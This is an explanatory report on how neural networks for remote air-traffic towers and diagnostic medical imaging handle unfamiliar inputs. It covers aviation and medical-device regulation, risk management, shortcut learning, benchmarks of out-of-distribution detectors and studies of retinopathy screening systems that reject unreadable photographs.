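Published error rates for tower networks in fog, at night or on unusual vehicles are hard to find, but developers' research plans suggest that reliability was a concern. From November 2022 to October 2025, Frequentis led a project with two Austrian research institutions to improve object detection by combining video with radar, flight plans and radio calls. FFG's project description, *SAFER* (2024), calls the existing object indication "far from reliable and accurate" enough for safety-critical decisions. Applicants for research funding have a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing products, but Frequentis was describing its own field.

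HUCAN, a project in the European Union's air traffic research programme SESAR, looked at how developers could prepare for certification while a system is still a prototype. It ran from September 2023 to February 2026 on a budget of just under €1 million, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *HUCAN* page. In the resulting method, developers describe the whole operation, including the people in it, list conditions that could disturb it, and build critical scenarios from those conditions. They assess each scenario for safety and other concerns such as liability, revise the design, and repeat the cycle.

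This method would help a tower's developers consider fog and unfamiliar vehicles together, if someone put both on the list. It offers less help with the network itself. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues list 15 assessment methods, none of them for learning assurance, and refer readers to existing work on it. They found that learning assurance has no direct counterpart in SESAR's development framework. A research team could therefore bring a camera network close to deployment before anyone asked whether its training images covered the airport's weather. Lanzi and colleagues suggest that projects describe the OD and ODD in documents that SESAR already requires, which would raise the question earlier.

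The experts who reviewed HUCAN's results, including EASA representatives, found the approach sound and useful, but developers among them had difficulty applying it and asked for practical guidelines.

### Controllers' reliance on the screen

In a conventional tower, a controller can check a network's output by looking out of the window. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, accepts cameras in such towers as a supplement to direct sight, for example to cover blind spots. In a remote tower, the controller and the network depend on the same cameras, so the controller's check is not independent. A dirty lens or fog can hide a vehicle from both.

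If the software has marked every vehicle correctly for months, a controller may also start searching the screen for boxes instead of vehicles, and be more likely to miss an unmarked vehicle. "If you start depending on automation, you lower your guard", Shem Malmquist, a pilot and flight instructor, told Scientific American.

SESAR's TRUSTY project studied controllers' trust directly. Its prototype, APSARA, detects objects and events in video of the airfield. It also transcribes radio calls and searches the text for signs of danger. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the technology is still at a low level of readiness. In the final experiment, in March 2025, 17 controllers managed simulated traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac airport by radio while supervising a second airfield, Muret-Lherm, with the help of AI alerts.

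ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes an experiment that examined how explanations affect trust and, by design, did not measure controllers' performance. The experiment therefore can't show whether controllers notice what the AI misses. To find out, researchers could make the system overlook some events and time how long controllers take to spot them. If better explanations raised trust without shortening those times, they could lead controllers to rely on the system too much.

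### An excavator on the runway in fog

Suppose a remote tower at a European airport uses a neural network trained to outline aircraft and ordinary airport vehicles in its camera images. Fog has reduced visibility to 400 metres. As an aircraft approaches, a contractor takes a wrong turn and drives an excavator onto the runway, 600 metres from the nearest camera. The excavator has no transponder, and the training images contain none like it. The table separates what the rules require from what a cautious provider would add.

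| Stage | Required by aviation rules | EASA guidance or industry standard | Good design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping vehicles away | Tower permission to enter; only essential vehicles in low visibility | | Stop construction and close the gates in fog |
| Monitoring the network | | Check visibility against the ODD and compute an OOD score | Test the monitor on foggy images with rare vehicles |
| Informing the controller | | Alert when conditions leave the permitted range | Remove the outlines and state the reason |
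| Checking independently | Whatever the provider's approved safety argument relies on | | A runway alarm that doesn't use the cameras |
| Recording | Radio calls and surveillance data | Video and the monitor's results | A sample of foggy images without detections |

Low-visibility procedures are the first safeguard. During these procedures, European rules of the air restrict people and vehicles on runways and taxiways to the essential minimum, and controllers leave more space between aircraft. These measures make an encounter less likely regardless of the network's output. But they rely on permissions and radio reports, and the excavator's driver has neither asked for permission nor reported anything.

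The camera can contribute very little. Meteorologists define visibility $V$ roughly as the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the fog falls to 5%. At a distance $d$, the remaining share of its contrast is

$$C(d) = 0.05^{\,d/V}$$

For the excavator, $d/V$ is 1.5 and about 1% of the contrast remains. If the fog has a grey level of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, even a black excavator would be only about two levels darker than the fog, a difference that camera noise can easily hide. About 91% of the contrast would remain in the 20-kilometre visibility of ED-240's reference condition.

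The network will therefore probably not outline the excavator. An OOD detector may flag the image because of the fog, but it would also do so if the runway were empty, so the flag doesn't show the controller that an excavator is there. A visibility sensor is the more dependable monitor. If the ODD's visibility limit is 1,500 metres, for example, the sensor shows that the network is outside its limits before the excavator arrives.

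The display should then show the controller a message that object detection is unavailable because of fog, since a screen without outlines could also mean an empty runway. ED-240's failure warnings wouldn't necessarily include this message, because they concern faults in the optical system rather than fog.

Detecting the excavator now depends on other surveillance. Surface radar can detect its metal body through fog, but the controller may need a moment to interpret an unlabelled echo. Systems that locate transponders would not show it. Some airports have no surface surveillance, and the FAA is installing a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles in poor weather at 220 towers that had none. If the European airport has no surface radar either, the last safeguard may be the pilot, who at 70 metres per second would cover the 400 metres of visible runway in less than six seconds.

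Suppose the radar does show the excavator, and the controller tells the aircraft to abort its landing. International standards for air traffic services require the provider to keep the radio and surveillance recordings for at least 30 days. EASA's guidance adds the monitor's results to these records, so investigators can check whether and when the fog warning appeared. The images are useful too if the system also saves frames without detections. People can use the radar track to find the excavator's position in each frame and label it. The developer can then test the next version of the network on those frames, and may learn the distance at which the excavator first becomes detectable in fog.

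## Rules for diagnostic imaging software

A company that sells software for reading scans needs approval for a product, whereas a control tower operator needs approval for a change to a whole service. In both the United States and the European Union, device law requires the manufacturer to show that the software is safe and works for its intended use, and to keep collecting evidence after the sale. Neither jurisdiction explicitly requires an OOD detector, but manufacturers must still deal with unfamiliar scans because they have broader duties to control foreseeable risks, test on representative data and disclose limitations.

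Suppose a manufacturer sells a network that checks frontal chest X-rays of adults for collapsed lungs and moves suspicious images to the front of the radiologist's queue. A hospital then buys an X-ray machine from a company whose machines produced none of the training images.

### Three US routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into classes I, II and III by increasing risk. The class, and whether a similar device already exists, determine the route to market:

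| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A comparable device is already legally on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to that device, called the predicate |
| De Novo request | No predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate | Safety and effectiveness, under controls that will also bind later devices of the same type |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, usually through the device's own clinical studies |

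Manufacturers take the 510(k) route for most imaging networks. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that flags suspected strokes, which created a class II device type for radiological triage software (21 CFR 892.2080). The manufacturer of the collapsed-lung network could use a device of this type as the predicate, but the network would have to meet the type's special controls. These require labelling that lists compatible imaging hardware and describes situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. No other binding US rule for this software comes closer to addressing unfamiliar input. But the rule requires only a description of such situations, which can cover only those the manufacturer knows about.

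The FDA continues to add device types in this way. On 30 November 2026 it codified special controls for software that analyses capsule endoscopy images, almost three years after it first classified such a device. The controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). Few imaging networks now need a PMA. In 2020 the FDA moved several kinds of detection software from class III to class II, including software that marks lung nodules on X-rays.

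The comparison with a predicate device required in a 510(k) shows little about how a network handles unfamiliar inputs. The FDA's main guidance on such software, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), includes a hypothetical example of a network that screens for heart disease. The network finds 87% of patients with the disease, and its predicate finds 82%. Both figures come from patients who met the conditions of a study. Two networks with the same purpose and similar scores can fail on different images because they learned from different data.

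### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA issued that guidance as a draft on 7 January 2025, and even a final version would be non-binding. Secondary sources can give the impression that it is already final. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes it as new guidance without saying that it is a draft. The headline of Fox's *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance* seems to refer to it, but the article is about a different document, on change control plans.

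The guidance was still a draft on 1 October 2026. That day, the FDA made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. For fiscal 2026, the agency had put the final version on its B-list, which contains documents it will publish if resources permit, according to its page *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

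Much of the draft concerns data. The FDA warns that a network can learn features specific to one scanner or hospital. If every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, for example, the network may learn to recognise rulers, and a test on similar photographs won't reveal the mistake. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and that developers have no access to the test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

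Test images from three hospitals can all come from the same make of X-ray machine. The FDA also asks manufacturers to describe the equipment used to collect their data and to report results separately by hospital and type of equipment, as well as by age, sex, race and disease. These results cover only the makes in the test set. If a manufacturer makes no specific claim about a subgroup, it doesn't need to test enough patients in it for a statistically firm result. For example, if the network finds all 30 collapsed lungs in the test images from one make of machine, its true miss rate for that make could still be as high as about 10%, the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three.

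Under the FDA's draft, the labelling should state all known limitations, including ones too mild for a formal warning. The FDA gives the example of a training set that included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. The draft also offers a model card, a short summary for users, with an entry for known circumstances in which inputs will not match the development data. There, the manufacturer could say that it has not tested the software on X-rays from other makers' machines.

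The validation study for the invented heart-screening network excluded patients with pacemakers, but the network's indications for use do not mention pacemakers. They cover patients over 22 with recordings from four compatible devices. A clinic that reads only the indications could use the network on patients whom the study excluded.

### When software rejects difficult images

Many products check image quality before the network runs and reject poor images. The FDA points out that this check can make a network look better than it is, because the rejected images may be hard to classify rather than poor in quality. In its example, two hypothetical phone apps use the same network to detect a skin disease, and the app that rejects more photographs appears more accurate.

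The FDA recommends counting the rejected cases and calculating the result as if the network had got all of them wrong. Suppose the manufacturer tests its software on 1,000 X-rays that show collapsed lungs. The quality check rejects 100, and the network finds 855 of the other 900:

$$\frac{855}{900} = 95\% \qquad\text{but}\qquad \frac{855}{1000} = 85.5\%$$

The same calculation works for an OOD detector that withholds answers. A hospital could use it to find the software's accuracy on accepted images and the share of patients for whom the software gives no answer. It would not show how many unfamiliar images the detector accepts.

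The FDA also recommends assessing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", to an extent that depends on the risk. Hospitals regularly replace X-ray machines, so a new make is foreseeable. A manufacturer could meet this recommendation by testing the network on images from machines it does not yet support and measuring how much accuracy falls.

### Updates without a new submission

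If the network performs poorly on the new machine, the manufacturer may want to retrain it, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the manufacturer get certain changes authorised in advance. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, with a new section on version control, as RAPS (2024) reported. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025, which the FDA's website marks as final.

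A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how updates reach users. If an update follows the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. The device must keep its intended use.

| Change to the X-ray software | Can a PCCP cover it? |
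|---|---|
| Retraining on more images from supported machines to find more collapsed lungs | Yes |
| Adding another maker's X-ray machine as a source of images | Yes, if the plan describes how to test it |
| Detecting broken ribs as well | No, because the intended use changes |
| Correcting an unforeseen failure by a method outside the plan | No; the ordinary rules on device changes apply |

PCCPs are therefore best suited to covariate shift that the manufacturer expects. They let the manufacturer quickly update the network to handle an unfamiliar scanner. A disease the network has no category for usually falls outside the plan, since adding a category tends to change the intended use. The plan also doesn't help the hospital until someone notices that the network is failing.

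### Monitoring after release

The FDA acknowledges in its 2025 draft that testing before release may not control all risks, because patients, diseases and equipment change. It adds that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance if the process is highly automated. It recommends a monitoring plan that tracks performance and possible causes of decline, such as shifts in input data, changes in how common the disease is, and corrupted files. The plan also sets out how the manufacturer will correct problems and inform users.

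The FDA's requirements for a monitoring plan depend on the route to market. It generally doesn't require one for a 510(k), the most common route, unless monitoring is a special control for that type of device. For a De Novo request, it can make monitoring a special control that later devices must also meet. For a PMA, it can make the plan a condition of approval. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a hospital may never connect a late diagnosis with an X-ray that the software left at the back of the queue.

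Measuring the network's accuracy in service also requires correct answers to compare its output with. The manufacturer could use radiologists' reports, but it needs access to them, and radiologists make mistakes too. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Its questions covered suitable metrics, sources of data, the role of users, and what should trigger a response when performance declines. The FDA proposed no new requirements in that request. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for views on monitoring again, in a discussion paper on generative AI devices.

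### The European route

The EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The official guidance on the rule puts software that triages critically ill patients in class IIb, so the collapsed-lung network would probably belong there.

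Manufacturers of such software in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation, then repeats the audit at least once a year. The regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable in its intended use, but sets no test for unfamiliar images. Scrutiny of how the software handles such images therefore depends largely on whether the notified body's reviewers ask which X-ray machines the evidence covers.

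European law is stricter than the US 510(k) route on monitoring. All manufacturers must have a post-market surveillance system that actively gathers performance data, and for class IIb devices they must update a safety report at least once a year. They generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for a death. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefits and risks. This last duty could expose a problem with a new scanner before anyone is badly hurt, provided hospitals record the network's misses as incidents.

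### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires a third party to assess the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. This change is unlikely to exempt the X-ray software, because the software is itself the medical device.

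Several of the Act's articles bear on unfamiliar scans:

| Article | Duty | Meaning for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The manufacturer's data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take the setting of use into account | Include the kinds of hospital and machine that will supply images |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system must be able to notice anomalies and unexpected performance | Show radiologists when the software has not assessed an image reliably |
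| 15 | The system must be accurate and robust throughout its life, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings | Keep working on slightly different images, or fail safely |
| 26 | Users must ensure that input data suit the intended purpose, as far as they control those data | The hospital checks whether its new machine is compatible |
| 72 | The manufacturer must actively collect and analyse performance data under a monitoring plan | Compare results between hospitals and machines |

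Under Article 15, manufacturers can achieve robustness through backup and fail-safe plans, which are close to the fallback described earlier. The article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" but sets no numerical threshold, which leaves room for argument about an image that nobody foresaw. Manufacturers can build the monitoring required by Article 72 into their existing post-market surveillance. The Act also has a counterpart to PCCPs. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment don't require a new assessment.

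These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by EU product safety law, including medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later. The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly, so a frozen network sold before August 2028 could remain exempt for years.

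Medical devices remain in Section A of the Act's Annex I, which lists the product laws that apply alongside the Act's own requirements. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. Aviation reaches the Act's requirements through its own legislation, under Article 108. For Section A products, the European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to limit individual duties through delegated acts where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. Limiting Article 72 might change little, since manufacturers of medical devices already have to monitor them. Limiting Article 15 would be harder to justify, because the Medical Device Regulation contains no equally specific duty of robustness.

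### Entering an unfamiliar scan in the risk file

The FDA and notified bodies expect manufacturers to manage risk according to ISO 14971. Under this standard, a manufacturer identifies hazards, works out how each could lead to harm, estimates the risk, reduces it and checks the result against experience in use. The companion guidance AAMI 34971 applies this process to machine learning and covers problems such as biased data and excessive trust in the output. The FDA's draft recommends an earlier edition, CR34971.

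The manufacturer could enter the new X-ray machine in its risk file like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software gives a collapsed lung a low score |
| Sequence of events | A hospital connects an untested machine; its image processing softens the edge of the lung; the network does not recognise the collapse; the X-ray stays in the ordinary queue |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with a collapsed lung waits hours for treatment |
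| Harm | Respiratory failure or death |

Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The probability is often split into two parts, the chance $P_1$ that the hazardous situation arises and the chance $P_2$ that it then causes harm:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

Suppose the hospital sees 100 collapsed lungs a year, ten of them on images from the new machine. The network misses 10% of cases on familiar images and 40% on the new ones, so the machine adds three misses a year. If the delay caused by a miss leads to serious harm one time in 50, the hospital can expect one additional serious injury about every 17 years and will probably never notice a pattern. Across 500 hospitals with the same machine, the expected total would be 30 additional serious injuries a year. Only the manufacturer or a regulator could see that total, and only if the hospitals share their data.

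The manufacturer can get the 40% figure only by testing on the new machine. It can't estimate the miss rate or frequency of a type of scan that nobody has anticipated. Guidance on ISO 14971 suggests judging a risk by its severity alone if its probability can't be estimated. This is a cautious way to treat unfamiliar input, but it applies only after the manufacturer has recorded the hazard in the risk management file.

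ISO 14971 ranks risk controls, with safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. The software could read the machine's make and model from the image file and reject images from models that the manufacturer has not tested. This check would always catch the new machine, but it would miss a supported machine with unusual settings or a disease absent from the training data. An OOD detector could serve as a protective measure for those cases. A list of compatible machines in the manual is the weakest control. The FDA likewise warns in its draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it.

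The response to an out-of-distribution alarm needs to be designed as carefully as the detector. If the software puts a rejected X-ray back in the ordinary queue, the patient waits as long as if the detector had missed it. The manufacturer could instead place rejected images ahead of those that the network considers normal, and tell the radiologist why. This would reduce the delay, but too many false alarms would delay urgent cases.

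IEC 62304 governs how the manufacturer develops and maintains the software. The manufacturer chooses a safety class by assuming the software will fail and considering what harm could follow, given any safeguards outside the software. A missed collapsed lung can be fatal, which points to class C, the strictest. A lower class might be justified if radiologists read every X-ray within minutes anyway. The classification does not rely on an estimated failure rate, so unfamiliar images cannot make it too optimistic. The standard's development steps give less protection because they depend on a complete written specification, which a perception network lacks.

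Newer standards address parts of this gap. IEEE 2801 covers the quality of data sets for medical AI, and the British standard BS 30440 sets out criteria for validating AI products in healthcare. The International Electrotechnical Commission has also been working on standards for testing medical devices that use machine learning (IEC 63450) and for evaluating their performance (IEC 63521). Manufacturers still have to justify their choice of controls under ISO 14971.

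### Named or only implied

No recommendation in the FDA's 2025 draft mentions OOD detection by name. The closest technical advice is in the cybersecurity section, where the FDA suggests strict checks that data conform "to expected patterns" to defend against altered inputs that deceive a network, and anomaly detection to defend against poisoned data. A manufacturer could use similar software to recognise an unfamiliar scanner, but the FDA suggests these measures as protection against attackers. Neither the Medical Device Regulation nor the AI Act uses the term "out-of-distribution".

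Medical regulators are less specific than EASA, which explicitly asks developers in its guidance to monitor whether inputs match the expected distribution. There are reasons for this difference. A radiologist often reads the scan as well, a check of the file header can identify many new scanners, and requiring a detector would achieve little without a minimum detection rate. The general duties also cover hazards that no detector would catch, such as a hospital using triage software to rule out disease.

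Two manufacturers can both comply with these rules while offering very different protection against unfamiliar scans. One may block images from untested machines and measure how well its detector works on the images that remain, while the other only adds a sentence to the manual. The FDA could narrow this difference through the special controls for triage software, for example by requiring manufacturers to report accuracy and rejection rates on images from machines that were not in the training data. This would not cover every unfamiliar scan, but it would give hospitals figures to compare before they connect a new machine.

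## Diagnostic images from new hospitals, scanners and diseases

Diagnostic networks often become less accurate at hospitals that supplied none of their training images. Researchers have measured this loss on chest X-rays since 2018 and found that one cause is networks learning to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. Detectors and quality checks catch some unfamiliar images, but they are better at catching images from a new scanner or blurred photographs than a new disease in a sharp image from a familiar machine.

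### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 93.1% on new images from those two sources, but only 81.5% on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% interval 74.5% to 88.5%) because that set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia.

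Even the 93.1% was misleading, as the network scored 80.5% on Mount Sinai images alone and 73.3% on NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1% of the NIH ones did, so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. A rule that ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 86.1%. The hospital was also easy to recognise, since a network trained to do so was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images.

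To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When one hospital had a much higher pneumonia rate than the other, the network improved on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. However, networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than on new images from their own hospital.

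In a more extreme case, during the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so every difference between the collections coincided with the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in this way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on the position of the shoulders in the picture and on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

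Better data collection only partly solves the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that one widely used public collection had differences in sharpness and contrast that could give away the diagnosis, but it found none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, when DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on images from a single Spanish region, the networks again did poorly elsewhere. The researchers warn that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, and if more men than women are infected, using sex to predict infection raises its test score without any evidence from the lungs.

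Performance can also fall within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 network had an AUROC of 76% on its original test images and 67% on a second set from the same institution, which included images from up to almost a year later.

### Detectors developed on photographs

If a network can tell hospitals apart almost perfectly, an OOD detector should be able to flag images from a new one, but that doesn't show it can flag a new disease. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three medical tasks. One network distinguished dividing cells from lookalikes on tissue slides, another named the instrument in video frames from gallbladder surgery, and the third separated brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of people without cognitive impairment. The "near" OOD images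 included other types of tumour, other surgical instruments, and brains with strokes or tumours.

The table gives the AUROC (in per cent) on near unfamiliar images for the five detectors compared earlier. The photograph column repeats Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet results.

| Method | Photographs | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans | Medical average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
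| Energy score | 75.9 | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | 71.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| ASH | 78.2 | 56.0 | 40.2 | 76.5 | 57.6 |

The ranking of the five detectors almost reverses between photographs and medical images. The Mahalanobis distance goes from worst to best, while the energy score does slightly worse than guessing on medical images. A manufacturer that chose a detector for medical images from the photograph benchmarks would probably choose badly. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the ranking changes because medical images vary less and fall into fewer categories, so their features form tighter clusters and distances become more informative.

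The logit scores failed because the networks were often more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When the surgical network labelled an instrument "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar frames and 94% on frames from robotic surgery on pigs, whose instruments were not in its training data.

One detector did much better than all the others, with a medical average of 96.1%. It computes Mahalanobis distances at many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours. But much of this result comes from changes in how the images look. The detector separated one group of tissue slides almost perfectly when the tumour type, species, scanner and laboratory had all changed, but its performance dropped sharply when only the tumour type had changed. It would therefore be a reasonable choice for detecting a new scanner, but a poor choice if the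 disease is new and the scanner is not.

Even these results are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the detectors on a sample of the near unfamiliar images. A manufacturer can do this only for kinds of image it already has.

### The quality gate in retinopathy screening

IDx-DR checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness if it isn't treated in time. In 2018 it became the first diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised to give a result without a clinician reading the image, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

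Before the diagnostic network gives a result, a separate algorithm checks whether the four photographs are good enough. It has independent detectors for focus, colour balance, exposure and the area of retina shown. If it rejects the set, it shows the operator within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After repeated failures, the software recommends drops that widen the pupil.

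*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, software that checks for more than mild diabetic retinopathy, in ten US primary care offices. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and about a quarter of the patients needed drops to widen their pupils. An expert reading centre made the reference diagnoses from better images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with the condition (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It gave a result for 819 of 852 patients (96.1%).

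Ten of the 33 patients without a result had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the other patients. One medical reason to expect a difference is that cataracts, which are themselves an eye disease, cloud the lens and spoil the photograph. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites an estimate that half of all patients with unreadable retinal photographs have significant eye disease. A refusal is therefore a reason to examine the patient.

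### Refusals in ordinary clinics

A system can reject a much larger share of images outside a trial. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics that used Google's retinopathy network. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images the system rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing images that they thought showed a healthy eye.

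Better photography can reduce the share of unreadable images. In a US comparison reported by MDedge, 42.5% of retinal photographs taken by medical assistants in primary care were unreadable, versus 14.5% in specialist clinics with a trained photographer.

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with examinations by ophthalmologists in 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. Unlike the US trial, the study used no eye drops for the photographs. The software rejected the images of 438 patients, and another 133 had no images or too few, so a third of patients received no result. Of these 571 patients, 130 (23%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 16% of those who received a result.

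The sensitivity of the whole service depends on what happens to patients who get no result. The percentages below are calculated from the patient counts in the two studies.

| Patients without a result | US trial | German study |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 87% | 90% |
| Counted as missed | 83% | 53% |
| All examined by a specialist | 88% | 94% |

The software is the same in every row, but the German service could find anywhere from about half to almost all of the diseased patients, depending on how many of those without a result went to their specialist appointment. If half of them went, the figure would be 73%. A strict quality gate is therefore safe only where patients can easily see a specialist. Sending everyone without a result to an ophthalmologist also takes up much of the capacity that the software is meant to free. In the German study, these patients would have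 made up 571 of 900 referrals.

The other system in the study, RetCAD, gives a severity score for every available image, including those it marks as poor. At the manufacturer's threshold, it found only 70% of the diseased patients who had images. Lowering the threshold raised this to 94%, but specificity fell from 94% to 69%. The service would then have referred 766 patients, fewer than with IDx-DR, and missed the same number of severe cases (two). But Poschkamp and colleagues chose the new threshold using the same patients, so it might do worse on other patients.

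A system's refusal to assess an image does less harm when a person is already waiting to read it. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The systems would decide which visits need a human grader, so the study counted an image that a system could not assess as a positive result. Human graders had classed the photographs from about 5,600 visits as ungradable. The table shows how many of these visits each of four systems would have passed to a person, calculated from the published detection rates.

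| System | Patients with referable disease detected | Ungradable visits sent to a person | All visits sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | about 84% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | about 96% | 48.5% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | about 51% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | about 36% | 22.8% |

MONA would save the most work, but it would have given a negative result for nearly two thirds of the visits that experts could not grade. Nobody could confirm those results from the photographs, although software may be able to read some photographs that people can't. EyeArt sent more of the ungradable visits to a person than NEC did, with far fewer referrals overall, so a system can be better at refusing ungradable images without refusing more often. All eight systems detected at least 95% of the most advanced cases, and their sensitivity for serious disease hardly varied between ethnic groups. This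 is good evidence that covariate shift between patient groups need not cause dangerous errors.

A screening service may still be useful if its system refuses many images. In a later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) screened 7,651 patients at nine sites. Google's system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists who checked its images detected 85%, with almost equal specificity. The service referred 31.5% of patients, including those with unreadable images or poor eyesight.

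Changing the labelling rule can affect the measured result as much as changing the images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a Dutch test in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 91% under one grading scale for retinopathy and 68% under another.

### A disease that no label covers

A quality gate checks whether a photograph is readable, so a sharp picture of an unfamiliar disease passes. In the US trial of IDx-DR, 26 patients had deposits or thinning in the retina that can indicate macular degeneration, and 11 had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The software flagged 13 of the 26 and 5 of the 11. It was not designed to detect either condition, so its result for the others, "retinopathy not detected", could be correct. But a patient may take that to mean their eyes are healthy. According to a study cited in *Diabetic Retinopathy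 Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, 44% of patients in a remote retinopathy screening programme had an eye disease unrelated to diabetes.

The same problem can arise on a chest X-ray. Suppose a patient has a parasitic cyst in the lung, and the software has labels for collapsed lungs, pneumonia and a dozen other findings, but not for cysts. The X-ray is sharp and comes from a supported machine. If the software mistakes the cyst for a tumour, a radiologist will still look at the image. If it instead gives every known finding a low score, the error is dangerous because a radiologist may not look.

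| Stage | Software assists a radiologist | Software reports normal X-rays alone |
|---|---|---|
| After the low scores | The X-ray stays in the ordinary queue | The software issues a report of "normal" |
| Who reads the X-ray | A radiologist | No radiologist, unless someone asks for one |
| How the error could come to light | The radiologist sees the cyst | The treating doctor doubts the report and requests a review |
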